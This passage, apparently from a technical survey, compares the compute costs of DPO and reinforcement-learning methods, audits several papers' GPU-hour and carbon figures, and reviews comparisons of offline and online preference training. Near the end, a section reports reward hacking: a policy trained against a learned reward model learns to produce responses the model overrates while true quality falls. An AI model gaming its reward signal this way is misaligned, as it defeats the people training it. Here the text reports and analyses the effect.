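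The measured 19 GPU-hours are seven times the 2.7 estimated from the operation count for an 8B model and 60,000 pairs at 40% of an H100's peak speed. The measured runs processed one pair at a time on each GPU and saved frequent checkpoints, and their GPU-hours cover the whole job, including loading. This sevenfold gap between two reasonable figures for plain DPO is larger than most published gaps between DPO and its variants, so you can learn very little about a variant by comparing its hours in one paper with DPO's hours in another.

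### Noise in the timings

Running both methods in the same code on the same machines removes most, but not all, of these differences. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) provides a useful test because its method should take almost exactly as long as DPO. The method estimates whether each pair's label is correct, reversed or a tie, and adjusts the loss to match. The estimate uses log-ratios that DPO already computes, so it needs no further passes through either model.

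They timed both methods on eight B200 GPUs with identical settings:

| Measurement | DPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run of 110 steps | 378 s | 377 s |
| Median time per step | 1.362 s | 1.110 s |
| Time per step, fastest of three windows | 1.312 s | 1.068 s |
| Time per step, slowest of three windows | 1.430 s | 1.190 s |

The medians from three windows of 500 steps make PLC-DPO look more than 18% faster than DPO, even though it does everything DPO does and a little more. Cho and colleagues say variation in data loading and logging may explain the gap, and conclude only that their method is not slower. Repeating the measurement did not expose the problem, because whatever caused the gap apparently affected all three windows of one method and not the other, leaving two ranges that do not overlap. If the measured speeds of two methods with nearly equal arithmetic can differ by 18%, a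 single timing cannot establish an overhead of 10% or 15%.

The total times are almost identical, but they are not sensitive to small differences in speed per step. At DPO's median speed, 110 steps take 150 seconds, so about 228 of the 378 seconds went to something else, probably start-up and slow early steps. A variant that was 10% slower per step would add only 15 seconds, or 4% of the total. The operation count is better evidence that PLC-DPO has no overhead.

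Step times also exclude the search for good hyperparameters. Cho and colleagues retrained PLC-DPO with 24 settings, changing one hyperparameter at a time, and its average win rate against DPO ranged from 52.9% to 64.4%. Every setting beat DPO, but a developer may need several training runs to get a result near the top of that range.

### An audit of TUR-DPO's figures

*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) reports cost as the time needed to reach a 65% win rate on HH, a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, with 7B and 8B models on eight A100s. The method has a model break each response into a small graph of claims and the links that support them, several times over. It rewards well-supported reasoning and gives less weight to preference pairs whose graphs are unstable or contain doubtful claims. Unlike many cost reports, the paper gives enough detail for an outsider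 to check most of the numbers.

| To reach a 65% win rate | DPO | TUR-DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens, reported | 3.6 billion | 3.1 billion | 3.3 billion |
| GPU-hours, reported | 48 | 42 | 67 |
| GPU-hours per billion tokens, calculated | 13.3 | 13.5 | 20.3 |
| Carbon emissions, reported | 20.0 kg | 8.7 kg | 28.0 kg |
| Carbon emissions, recalculated | 10.0 kg | 8.7 kg | 13.9 kg |

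The paper reports that TUR-DPO has an overhead of about 15% relative to DPO, and attributes it to building and checking the graphs. But TUR-DPO used 12.5% fewer GPU-hours in total (42 against DPO's 48), so the 15% can only refer to GPU time for a given amount of data. The reported tokens and hours imply an overhead of about 2% per token. Rounding in the published figures could put it anywhere between −4% and 7%, but not at 15%. With a 15% overhead, TUR-DPO would have needed about 47.5 GPU-hours, almost as many as DPO. The 15% may come from reading the comparison backwards, since DPO's total is 14% higher than TUR-DPO's.

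An appendix reports another overhead figure, 9% for building three graphs per response. That figure is relative to TUR-DPO with one graph, so it does not settle the question either.

The difference in tokens also depends on the target win rate. At 67%, DPO needs 5.0 billion tokens and TUR-DPO needs 4.8 billion, a much smaller gap. With a 2% overhead per token, TUR-DPO would still use slightly less GPU time than DPO to reach that target. With a 15% overhead, it would use about 10% more.

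**The carbon figures.** The paper assumes that each GPU draws 400 watts, multiplies by 1.3 for cooling and other losses in the data centre, and takes 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. That comes to 0.208 kg per GPU-hour:

$$48 \times 0.4 \times 1.3 \times 0.4 \approx 10.0 \text{ kg}$$

The same formula reproduces TUR-DPO's published emissions figure exactly, but the published figures for DPO and PPO are twice what it gives. The published figures therefore show TUR-DPO emitting 56% less than DPO, while applying the formula to both methods gives a reduction of 12.5%, the same as the saving in hours.

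**The hours.** DPO needs about $8N$ FLOPs per token, including the reference model. For the smaller of the two models, with 7 billion parameters, processing 3.6 billion tokens in 48 GPU-hours would require each GPU to sustain

$$\frac{3.6 \times 10^9 \times 8 \times (7 \times 10^9)}{48 \times 3{,}600} \approx 1.17 \times 10^{15} \text{ FLOPs per second}$$

An A100's peak is $0.312 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second, so the run would have to be 3.7 times as fast as the hardware allows. The paper may count tokens differently, but none of the plausible alternatives brings the required speed below the peak. Caching the reference model's log-probabilities would lower it to 2.8 times the peak. If the token count also includes each prompt twice while the software processes it only once, the required speed is still about twice the peak. At a realistic 40% of peak speed, 48 GPU-hours are enough for roughly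 0.4 billion tokens, a ninth of the reported number.

The figures do fit if "GPU-hours" means hours on the whole eight-GPU machine. DPO's run would then have used 384 GPU-hours, at about 47% of peak speed, which is high but possible. The paper also reports a throughput of 23,100 for TUR-DPO without giving a unit. If that is tokens per second for the whole machine, 3.1 billion tokens would take 37 hours, close to the reported 42. This reading is an inference, because the paper does not state it. If it is right, the ratios between the three methods still hold, but the reported GPU-hours are too low by a factor of eight, and DPO's emissions would be about 80 kg.

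These runs were also very long. Going by the average text lengths in the appendix, 3.6 billion tokens is about 21 passes over all 614,000 of the paper's preference pairs, whereas Mahadik and colleagues trained for one pass. TUR-DPO stores its graphs and reuses them in later passes, so a long run spreads the overhead of building them over more training. A single-pass run should have a higher relative overhead.

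Abas and colleagues give a median of 0.88 seconds per update for TUR-DPO and 1.41 for PPO, but according to a note, TUR-DPO's time covers only the forward pass and loss, while PPO's includes rollouts and critic updates. Two of ten PPO runs also crashed or needed a manual restart. If those two had run to full length before failing, the average training time per finished PPO model would have been 25% higher than the time for one successful run.

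### What a usable cost report states

- The GPU model, the number of GPUs, and whether "hours" means GPU-hours or wall-clock hours.
- The model's size, whether training updates all the weights or uses LoRA, and the number of pairs, tokens and passes over the data, with a definition of a token that covers prompts and padding.
- The time for DPO in the same code on the same hardware, with packing and caching either on for both methods or off for both.
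- Separate figures for generating data, scoring it and training on it, including any data that came free from elsewhere.
- The number of tuning runs and failed runs for each method, and the hours spent on evaluation.
- Timings from several separate jobs, with their spread.
- For time-to-target claims, the score at several levels of compute, so that the result does not depend on one chosen target.

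## How much more compute does RLHF use than DPO in measured runs?

In published measurements, reinforcement learning takes from 1.4 to more than 100 times as much compute as DPO. Counting the operations for one response per prompt, including reward-model training, gives a factor of about two. Most of the spread comes from slow generation, the number and length of the rollouts, and what the experimenters chose to count.

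### An early measurement

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, compared PPO with three offline methods on an 8B model and about 100,000 samples. PPO took 730 A100-hours. Conditional alignment, the best of the offline methods, took 65, including data preparation. Unlike DPO, conditional alignment uses a reward model to score each stored response, adds the score to the prompt, and trains the policy by supervised learning to write responses that match their scores. Users then include a high score in their prompt to get a good answer.

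The difference in operation counts explains only a small part of this 11-fold gap. Scoring a response and training on it takes $8NT$ operations, while PPO takes $22NT$, or 2.75 times as many, with the one update epoch that Hu and colleagues used. If the responses averaged 500 tokens, the GPUs in the PPO run operated at only about 1% of their peak speed.

Hu and colleagues spread PPO's four models over 12 eight-GPU machines. An 8B model did not need that many, but they wanted to find the problems that would arise with models of around 70B. They attribute the gap mainly to machines waiting for one another and to slow generation. They acknowledge that their PPO system was not fully optimized, because the only acceleration they used for generation was kernel fusion, which merges several small GPU operations into one. The 730 hours therefore reflect the RLHF software of 2023 and are a poor guide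 to how much compute RLHF uses now.

### The published ratios

PPO used roughly 8 to 18 times as much compute as DPO when Ivison and colleagues trained 13B models on UltraFeedback. PPO took three days on a 256-size pod of Google's TPUv3 processors, training the reward model took about 10 hours, and DPO took 9 hours. The researchers used pods of two sizes, 128 and 256, and do not specify which one DPO ran on. The ratio is 8 if DPO ran on the larger pod and the reward model's training is not counted. It is about 18 if DPO ran on the smaller pod and the count includes training the reward model on the larger pod.

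*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives GPU-hours for each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Each model goes through DPO and then reinforcement learning. The "Instruct" models answer directly, while the "Think" models write out long chains of reasoning first.

The table sets these beside two ratios from papers on DPO variants, TUR-DPO's 67 GPU-hours to 48 and DMAPO's 6.5 to 2.0.

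| Comparison | Model size | Data | Hardware | What the hours cover | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and DPO, in the TUR-DPO paper | 7B and 8B | HH dialogues | A100 | Training to a 65% win rate | 1.4 |
| REINFORCE++ and DPO, in the DMAPO paper | 7B | UltraFeedback | A100 | Scoring and training | 3.3 |
| RL and DPO stages, Olmo 3 Instruct | 32B / 7B | Olmo 3's own | H100 | Final runs | 7.4 / 17 |
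| PPO and DPO, Ivison and colleagues | 13B | UltraFeedback | TPUv3 | Training, with or without the reward model | 8–18 |
| PPO and conditional alignment, Hu and colleagues | 8B | 100,000 samples | A100 | Training and data preparation | 11 |
| RL and DPO stages, Olmo 3 Think | 7B / 32B | Olmo 3's own | H100 | Final runs | 34 / 145 |

The OXRL study, which compares many training algorithms, reports a 46-fold gap.

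### Why the ratios differ so much

Long responses slow reinforcement learning much more than DPO, because reinforcement learning has to generate each response token by token, while DPO processes all the tokens of a stored response at once. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two stages of reinforcement learning for a Cantonese reasoning model. For the 8B version, generation took 37% of the time in the first stage and 81% in the second. In the second stage of a larger version, the average rollout was about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the wall-clock time.

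Changing the number of rollouts and epochs can nearly quadruple a published ratio of RLHF to DPO compute, even with the same algorithm and software. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports training times for GRPO on 64 H100s. A 0.8B model took 61 hours with the basic settings, 119 with twice as many rollouts, and 223 with both the rollouts and the epochs doubled. For a 9B model, doubling both raised the time from 93 hours to 366.

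Update epochs on existing rollouts matter less, because they add only training, which runs much faster than generation.

Training the reward model added about 14% to PPO's time in Ivison and colleagues' runs, assuming both used the same pod. A developer who downloads a reward model, or checks answers with a program, avoids this extra time. Preparing data for DPO can take much longer. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) includes the time needed to generate and score training images in DPO's total. On eight A100s, DPO took 2.99 hours and GRPO took 2.92. The experimenters matched the two budgets on purpose, so these times don't measure the gap between the methods, but they show that DPO loses much of its compute advantage when it has to produce its own pairs.

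*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* reports one comparison in which DPO with LoRA took 150 minutes on one A40 and PPO took 106 minutes on one A100. PPO used 29% fewer GPU-hours, but the A100 is the faster GPU. Adjusted for the difference in arithmetic speed, DPO would take roughly 71 minutes on an A100, and PPO's time is 1.5 times that. This ratio applies only to DPO with LoRA.

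The ratio depends on whether the two methods are compared on equal data or equal results. The lowest ratio in the table comes from training both methods until they reach the same win rate. Based on the paper's token counts, DPO needed about 21 passes over its data to reach that rate. A single pass would have used far less compute and made the ratio far higher, but DPO would probably have missed the target.

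### Removing the critic saves little time

GRPO needs 36% fewer operations per response than PPO when the critic is as large as the policy, but the time saved can be much smaller. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for five online methods with a 7B policy on two H100s, using a dataset of helpful dialogues. RLOO, like GRPO, replaces the critic by comparing several responses to the same prompt. Iterative SFT and the paper's proposed method, DAR, both train on fresh responses with a supervised loss.

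| Method | Minutes per batch | Saving relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 14.10 | – |
| GRPO | 12.85 | 9% |
| RLOO | 12.69 | 10% |
| DAR | 12.54 | 11% |
| Iterative SFT | 11.79 | 16% |

Iterative SFT makes only one gradient update per batch and has no critic, yet it takes 84% as long as PPO. Most of the time must therefore go to work that all five methods share, mainly generating and scoring responses. Scoring took an unusual amount of compute here because a 72B language model wrote a judgement of each response.

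The 9% is a rough estimate of how much training time a critic adds. He and colleagues used a critic of only 1.5B parameters, and a full-sized one would have added more. PPO also made four update epochs on each batch, apparently against one for GRPO, so part of the 9% comes from the extra epochs. But GRPO sampled four responses to each prompt. If a batch of 512 means 512 prompts, GRPO generated four times as many responses as PPO, which would hide some of the time it saved by not having a critic.

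Dropping the critic leaves generation in place, so it moves RLHF only a small part of the way towards DPO's cost.

### What faster software has changed

RLHF software has improved a great deal since 2023. Besta and colleagues catalogue more than a dozen systems, including OpenRLHF, HybridFlow and Asynchronous RLHF. These systems use different combinations of a few techniques, such as placing generation and training on separate GPUs, overlapping the stages, and splitting each model across GPUs to suit each stage.

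*NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes a later version of the Nvidia toolkit that Hu and colleagues used, now with a dedicated engine for fast generation. It ran PPO on Llama 3.1 405B with 1,008 H100s, and the average step took 164.6 seconds:

| Part of the step | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | 140.1 | 85% |
| Computing log-probabilities | 17.2 | 10% |
| Training | 5.6 | 3% |
| Other | 1.7 | 1% |

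Generation needs at most a third as much arithmetic as training the policy, yet it took 25 times as long. Doubling the speed of generation would shorten the step by 43%, compared with less than 2% for doubling the speed of training.

Olmo 3's developers benefited from more than a year of further software progress. They used continuous batching, which starts a new response as soon as one finishes. Morrison and colleagues estimate that 54% of the compute would have been wasted without it. The developers also ran generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs. Even so, generating a batch took about eight times as long as training on it, and the training GPUs were idle for about 75% of the run.

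GPU utilization during generation stays low even on newer hardware. *OPPO* (2025) measured it below 40% on the A40, the A100 and the much newer H200. The same paper found that letting generation run ahead of training can harm learning. When the policy learned from responses that were five versions old, the reward rose more slowly per step and the final model was worse. A system that uses this method to shorten each step may therefore need more steps, so its speed-up per step can overstate the saving in total training time.

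DPO's software has become faster too. Sequence packing alone made it 2.5 times as fast on UltraFeedback. If RLHF software doubles in speed over the same period, the absolute saving is large, but the ratio of RLHF's compute to DPO's still rises by a quarter. The 11-fold gap of 2023 therefore can't be updated using only the speed-ups that RLHF systems have reported since.

### DPO and reinforcement learning in open model reports

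Olmo 3 is the most detailed case because one team ran both stages on the same cluster. The ratios here are calculated from Morrison and colleagues' figures for the final runs.

| Model | DPO, GPU-hours | RL training, GPU-hours | RL generation, GPU-hours | Ratio in GPU-hours | Ratio in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 225 | 472 | 3,305 | 17 | 28 |
| 32B Instruct | 775 | 2,853 | 2,853 | 7.4 | 9.8 |
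| 7B Think | 286 | 4,880 | 4,880 | 34 | 44 |
| 32B Think | 661 | 27,400 | 68,500 | 145 | 196 |

The two stages had different goals. DPO trained the models on preference pairs, while the reinforcement learning stage used verifiable rewards, which are based on automatic checks such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Reinforcement learning also started from the DPO-trained model. The table therefore shows how a developer divided compute between two successive stages, but not how much compute either method would need to achieve the other's goal.

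DPO took about as long for the Think models as for the Instruct models, so the rise in the RL-to-DPO ratio at 32B, from 7.4 for Instruct to 145 for Think, comes from reinforcement learning. The Think models' rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the 32B Think run trained on 33 times as many tokens as the 32B Instruct run.

The developers also chose how long to continue reinforcement learning, which can go on for as long as the scores keep improving, whereas a DPO run ends when it has gone through its pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the first reinforcement learning runs for 32B Think took about five days. The team later continued the best one for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1. If every GPU was allocated throughout, the extension alone used about 113,000 GPU-hours, or 170 times as many as the final DPO run. This exceeds Morrison and colleagues' total of 95,900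 GPU-hours for the whole stage, so the two accounts probably do not cover exactly the same period.

Including experiments and failed runs narrows the gap. Across all four models, reinforcement learning used 59 times as many GPU-hours as DPO in the final runs but 21 times as many over the whole project. Development took 97% of all DPO compute because the final runs were short and the team tried many alternatives before settling on them.

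Both ratios leave out the compute used to generate DPO's data. The team used 4.9 million GPU-hours on a separate supercomputer to generate synthetic data for several stages, and the accounts do not include a figure for DPO's share. That supercomputer's processors are slower than H100s, but even 1% of those hours would be 25 times the GPU-hours of all four final DPO runs combined.

*CantoneseLLM v2* gives a rougher comparison. Its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts, while continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization took 327 combined. Reinforcement learning therefore used at least five times as much compute as preference optimization, and probably far more, but here too the stages had different goals.

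### The range that the evidence supports

For models that write answers of ordinary chat length, reinforcement learning usually takes about 3 to 20 times as much compute as one DPO run on existing preference pairs. This range comes from a few measurements, and the Olmo 3 Instruct runs among them used verifiable rewards instead of a reward model fitted to human preferences.

A ratio near 3 is plausible when responses are short, the policy generates few per prompt, there is no critic, and a suitable reward model already exists. It can fall below 3 if DPO makes many passes over its data or has to generate its own pairs. A ratio near 20 is more likely with a full-sized critic, a newly trained reward model, many rollouts, or generation software that leaves the GPUs mostly idle.

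Long reasoning raises the ratio of RLHF compute to DPO compute to between 30 and 150 in the Olmo 3 runs. The ratio has no fixed upper limit because the developer decides how many rollouts to generate and how long each can be.

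## What does RLHF's extra compute buy, and can a direct method get it for less?

When PPO and DPO learn from the same preference pairs, PPO usually produces a slightly better model. Much of its advantage seems to come from training on responses the current policy generates. Direct methods that also train on such responses have matched reinforcement learning in some experiments, but generating the data uses up much of the compute that DPO saves.

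### PPO and DPO on the same pairs

Ivison and colleagues ran the main controlled comparison in 2024. They started from Tülu 2, a 13B model based on Llama 2, and trained it with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets of up to 60,908 pairs each. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset, so both methods had the same preference labels. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks. The four columns on the right give PPO's score minus DPO's.

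| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Reasoning | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
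| **Mean** | 57.7 | 58.4 | +1.3 | +2.9 | +2.3 | −2.5 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The results by category are less consistent. PPO's whole safety gain over DPO comes from Chatbot Arena, where the researchers suggest the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. Both methods made the model less safe on that dataset, lowering its safety score from 91.8 after SFT to 79.4 with PPO and 67.3 with DPO. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points behind DPO on safety.

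Coding is the more reliable gain, since PPO led on all five datasets. On three of them, though, DPO lowered the coding score below the SFT model's, so PPO's lead partly reflects DPO's drop. PPO's models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on maths problems, which may explain the gain in reasoning.

The data mattered more than the algorithm. DPO on UltraFeedback scored higher than PPO on any of the other four datasets. Switching from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback, with the same number of pairs, raised DPO's score by 3.2 points, more than four times PPO's average lead over DPO. PPO used roughly 8 to 18 times as much compute as DPO. The experiment matched labelled data but not compute, so it didn't test whether DPO could put the extra compute to use.

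PPO can benefit from a larger reward model and from unlabelled prompts, neither of which plain DPO can use. On UltraFeedback, replacing the 13B reward model with a 70B one raised PPO's average from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that gain came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. With a 13B critic and one update epoch, the larger reward model adds about 40% to the arithmetic per response, and it also takes more compute to train. When PPO used GSM8K's training problems as prompts, accuracy reached 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model.

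The researchers also tried both methods on an 8B Llama 3 model. DPO scored 64.1, while PPO scored 64.9 with an 8B reward model and 65.8 with a 70B one. (A sentence in the paper reports DPO ahead, but the results table shows the opposite.) Adding more maths and coding prompts cut PPO's score to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3, so PPO's extra compute does not guarantee a better model.

### Why the policy's current responses may matter

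The leading explanation for PPO's advantage is that it trains on responses generated by the current policy, known as on-policy data, whereas DPO trains on responses that other models or an earlier version of the policy generated before training began.

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both stored responses become less likely. In the wine example, the reference model gave the stain advice a log-probability of −40 and the colour lecture −35. Suppose the policy moves them to −42 and −40. The log-ratios are then −2 and −5. The gap is 3, as it was when the advice became more likely and the lecture less likely, so the loss is also the same. But the policy has now moved probability away from both answers and towards others that the dataset may not contain, and the loss doesn't measure how good those are. PPO would sample some of them and score them.

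Stored pairs also become less informative as the policy improves. Once the policy reliably gives cleaning advice, it no longer learns much from a pair that compares such advice with a lecture about colour. It would learn more from comparing two of its own answers, such as one that suggests blotting the stain and one that suggests applying white vinegar.

Early evidence fits this account. According to Ivison and colleagues, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO did poorly when its training responses were unlike those of the starting model. PPO did better on safety and code, as did a version of DPO that partly regenerated its data.

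Meta nevertheless chose DPO for Llama 3 in the same year. According to its technical report, DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta used DPO in rounds, with new preference data for each. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach to developers who can pay for enough human labelling. Llama 3 is therefore evidence for DPO with regularly refreshed data, but provides little evidence about DPO on a fixed set of old responses.

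### Giving DPO fresh responses

If on-policy data explains the gap, DPO should catch up when it trains on responses from the current policy. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested this by varying how often the model that generates the responses is updated. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trains while another generates responses, and the trained weights are copied to the generator after every $s$ updates. Online training uses $s = 1$. Offline training never updates the generator, so all the responses come from the starting model. Intermediate values of $s$ give what they call semi-online training.

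For maths, a program checked each answer, and DPO paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one. For chat, an existing 8B reward model scored the responses, and DPO paired the best with the worst. The offline and online runs therefore used the same source of judgements. GRPO was the reinforcement learning baseline.

The maths columns show the percentage of correct answers. The chat columns show scores on two benchmarks with GPT-4o as the judge.

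| Method | $s$ | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

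Online DPO performed about as well as GRPO and far better than offline DPO. In maths, responses up to 100 updates old were as useful as new ones. The chat results are less clear. With responses up to 10 updates old ($s = 10$), DPO achieved most of online DPO's improvement over offline DPO on AlpacaEval, but only about 40% of it on Arena-Hard. With GPT-4-1106 as a second judge, it scored almost as well as online DPO on both.

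The chat experiment may overstate the benefit of fresh responses. It used only 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 steps, or about 48 passes. Online training gets new responses on every pass. If the offline run reused its first set, some of the gap between the two runs comes from repetition rather than the age of the responses. The gap was smaller in the maths runs, where repetition is a less likely explanation because they drew on more than 250,000 problems.

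Fresh data also made DPO harder to train. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw runs diverge suddenly, and had to change the optimizer's settings to prevent it. In maths, online DPO sometimes collapsed into very short answers unless they updated the reference model along with the generator. In chat, $s = 100$ was too unstable to use. Extra tuning runs are therefore likely to use up some of the compute that DPO saves.

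### What regeneration costs

Lanchantin and colleagues did not report training times, so the compute has to be estimated from an operation count. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, estimate that online DPO with eight samples per prompt takes 688 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, while ordinary DPO takes twice as much.

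That figure is far too high for modern software. With a 128-token prompt and a maximum length of 512, they calculate the cost of one sample as

$$\frac{(128+511) \times (512-128)}{2 \times 512} \approx 240 \text{ forward passes}$$

which the paper gives as 256. The formula assumes that the model processes the entire text again for each new token. With a KV cache, each token passes through the model only once, so a full-length sample takes the same arithmetic as one forward pass. With that correction, online DPO costs about 8 times as much as supervised fine-tuning, or 4 times as much as ordinary DPO.

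The operation count used for the other methods gives a similar answer. With eight responses per prompt and a reward model as large as the policy, the cost of one pair is

$$\underbrace{8 \times 2NT}_{\text{generating}} + \underbrace{8 \times 2NT}_{\text{scoring}} + \underbrace{16NT}_{\text{DPO update}} = 48NT$$

This is three times the $16NT$ for a stored pair. The ratio is lower than the corrected figure from Deng and colleagues mainly because they also count reward model training and leave out DPO's reference passes. GRPO needs $112NT$ for a group of eight responses because it trains on all of them, while DPO trains on two. Using more of the responses doesn't seem to help DPO. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, performance barely changed.

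Generation runs more slowly than training, so the cost in hours is higher. The three parts of the count happen to be equal. If generation takes $g$ times as long as training for the same arithmetic, and scoring runs at training speed, then online DPO takes

$$\frac{\text{time for online DPO}}{\text{time for DPO on stored pairs}} = g + 2$$

With $g = 1$, online DPO takes 3 times as long as DPO on stored pairs, which matches the ratio of their operation counts. With $g = 10$, it takes 12 times as long. If a PPO run spends 70% of its time on generation, $g$ is about 23, and online DPO would take about 25 times as long as DPO on stored pairs. Online DPO would then take only about 14% less time than GRPO, even though it needs 57% fewer operations.

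Some generated responses are also wasted. In the maths task, about half the prompts produced only correct or only incorrect answers, so DPO couldn't form a pair from them. Each usable pair therefore took about twice as much generation as the formula gives. GRPO loses those prompts too, because every response in such a group gets a relative score of zero.

Semi-online training generates the same number of responses in less time, because the software can produce all the responses between two refreshes in parallel. With $s = 100$, 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, it can generate 51,200 responses at once, which is enough to keep many GPUs busy and to stop a few long answers from holding up each step. This lowers $g$ in the formula and leaves everything else the same.

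### Regenerating in rounds

Sun and colleagues compared this approach with others, using a 340B reward model from Nvidia to define what counted as a good answer. The same reward model labelled the training data and evaluated the finished models, so the results measure how well each method optimized its stated target, without the noise of a public benchmark.

Their method, RPO, is close to DPO. DPO uses only the fact that one response beat another, while RPO also uses the size of the difference. It trains the policy until the gap between its implicit rewards matches the gap between the reward model's scores:

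$$\beta(\rho_w - \rho_l) \;\approx\; \eta\,\big(r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $r^*$ is the reward model's score and $\eta$ sets its scale. If the stain advice scores 1.5 and the colour lecture 0.5, the target gap is 1.0 when $\eta = 1$. DPO is the special case in which the target gap is infinite.

RPO can run in four ways. The last column shows how often the judge preferred each resulting 70B model to the SFT model on chat prompts from the same source as the training prompts.

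| Variant | Who writes the responses | Reference model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | SFT model, before training | Fixed | 75.9% |
| Online | Current policy, at every step | Fixed | 85.7% |
| Iterative offline | Latest policy, before each round | Updated each round | 90.3% after three rounds |
| Iterative online | Current policy, at every step | Updated each round | 90.1% after three rounds |

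Two rounds of iterative offline training reached 85.2%, almost level with a single online run, and after three rounds the two approaches were indistinguishable. An 8B model trained with ordinary DPO in rounds also improved, from 68.0% to 76.1% and then 83.0%. Sun and colleagues recommend iterative offline training as a compromise because it can generate each round's data in parallel and is less prone to exploiting flaws in the reward model.

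These gains cannot all come from fresh responses, because the later rounds also added more training. The first round covered 120,000 prompts and each of the next two covered 100,000, many of them new. A fair comparison would also give the offline method the same number of updates on responses from the SFT model, which the experiment did not do.

The 70B online run used much less data. Because compute was limited, it ran for at most 250 steps and trained on about 16,000 prompts with four responses each. Even including scoring by the 340B judge, this took roughly a third as many operations as training offline on four stored responses to each of the 120,000 prompts. The online model still won more often, so fresh responses can reduce the number of updates needed, which offsets some of the time spent on generation.

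### The reward model decides whether regeneration pays

In those runs, the online method had direct access to the judge. Sun and colleagues repeated the runs with a reward model that they trained on the stored preference pairs, as a developer with only human labels would have to do.

| Model | Offline DPO | Online RPO, judge's own scores | Online RPO, learned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 70.5% | 78.6% | 57.3% |
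| 70B | 81.7% | 85.7% | 52.9% |

With the learned reward model, online training did much worse than offline DPO and barely improved on the SFT model. The policy's scores from the learned model kept rising while its scores from the judge fell. This is called reward hacking, where the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Generating more responses makes the problem worse because more of these overrated responses turn up in training.

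The result conflicts with the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, in which PPO with a learned reward model beat DPO on all five datasets. Differences in reward model quality may explain the conflict. Sun and colleagues used a simple method to train theirs, with one pass over the data, and say that better training methods may be needed. A developer can avoid the problem of a weak reward model by using an automatic checker instead, or reduce it by using a strong existing reward model. Without either, the extra compute may produce a worse model than plain DPO.

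### Getting part of the gain from stored responses

Another approach improves the labels on existing pairs instead of repeatedly generating new responses. Deng and colleagues add small classifiers that read the policy's internal activations and estimate how safe each response is. These estimates determine how strongly DPO should prefer one response to the other, and the classifiers update as the policy changes during training.

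The paper measured the share of unsafe answers to provocative prompts, averaged over three benchmarks and two automatic judges. For Llama-2-7B, the share was 25.7% with DPO, 21.4% with the paper's method and 17.1% with online DPO, so the method achieved half of online DPO's improvement over DPO. For the 13B model, it achieved about a third. The paper claims a 300-fold saving in compute over online DPO, but that figure assumes generation without a KV cache. With caching, the saving in arithmetic is about fourfold. Even that overstates the saving, because the method samples its own responses before training and the paper counts this step as a single forward pass.

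Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, question whether fresh responses are the main reason that iterative DPO does better than offline DPO. Iterative DPO normally also trains a separate model to judge the new responses, while offline DPO does not. Iterative DPO performed better in their tests, which gave both methods the same initial preference data and used small Pythia models of 1.4B and 2.8B parameters. But a separate preference model, trained from the same checkpoint, also estimated the true preference probabilities better than DPO's implicit reward did, and judged newly generated responses more accurately.

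They conclude that on-policy data is only part of the explanation, and propose an offline method called DP3O to capture the other part. It trains a separate preference model on the stored pairs, then uses that model's probabilities as soft labels for DPO. If $q$ is the estimated probability that the chosen response really is better, the loss for a soft label is

$$-q \log \sigma\big(\beta(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big) - (1-q)\log \sigma\big(-\beta(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)$$

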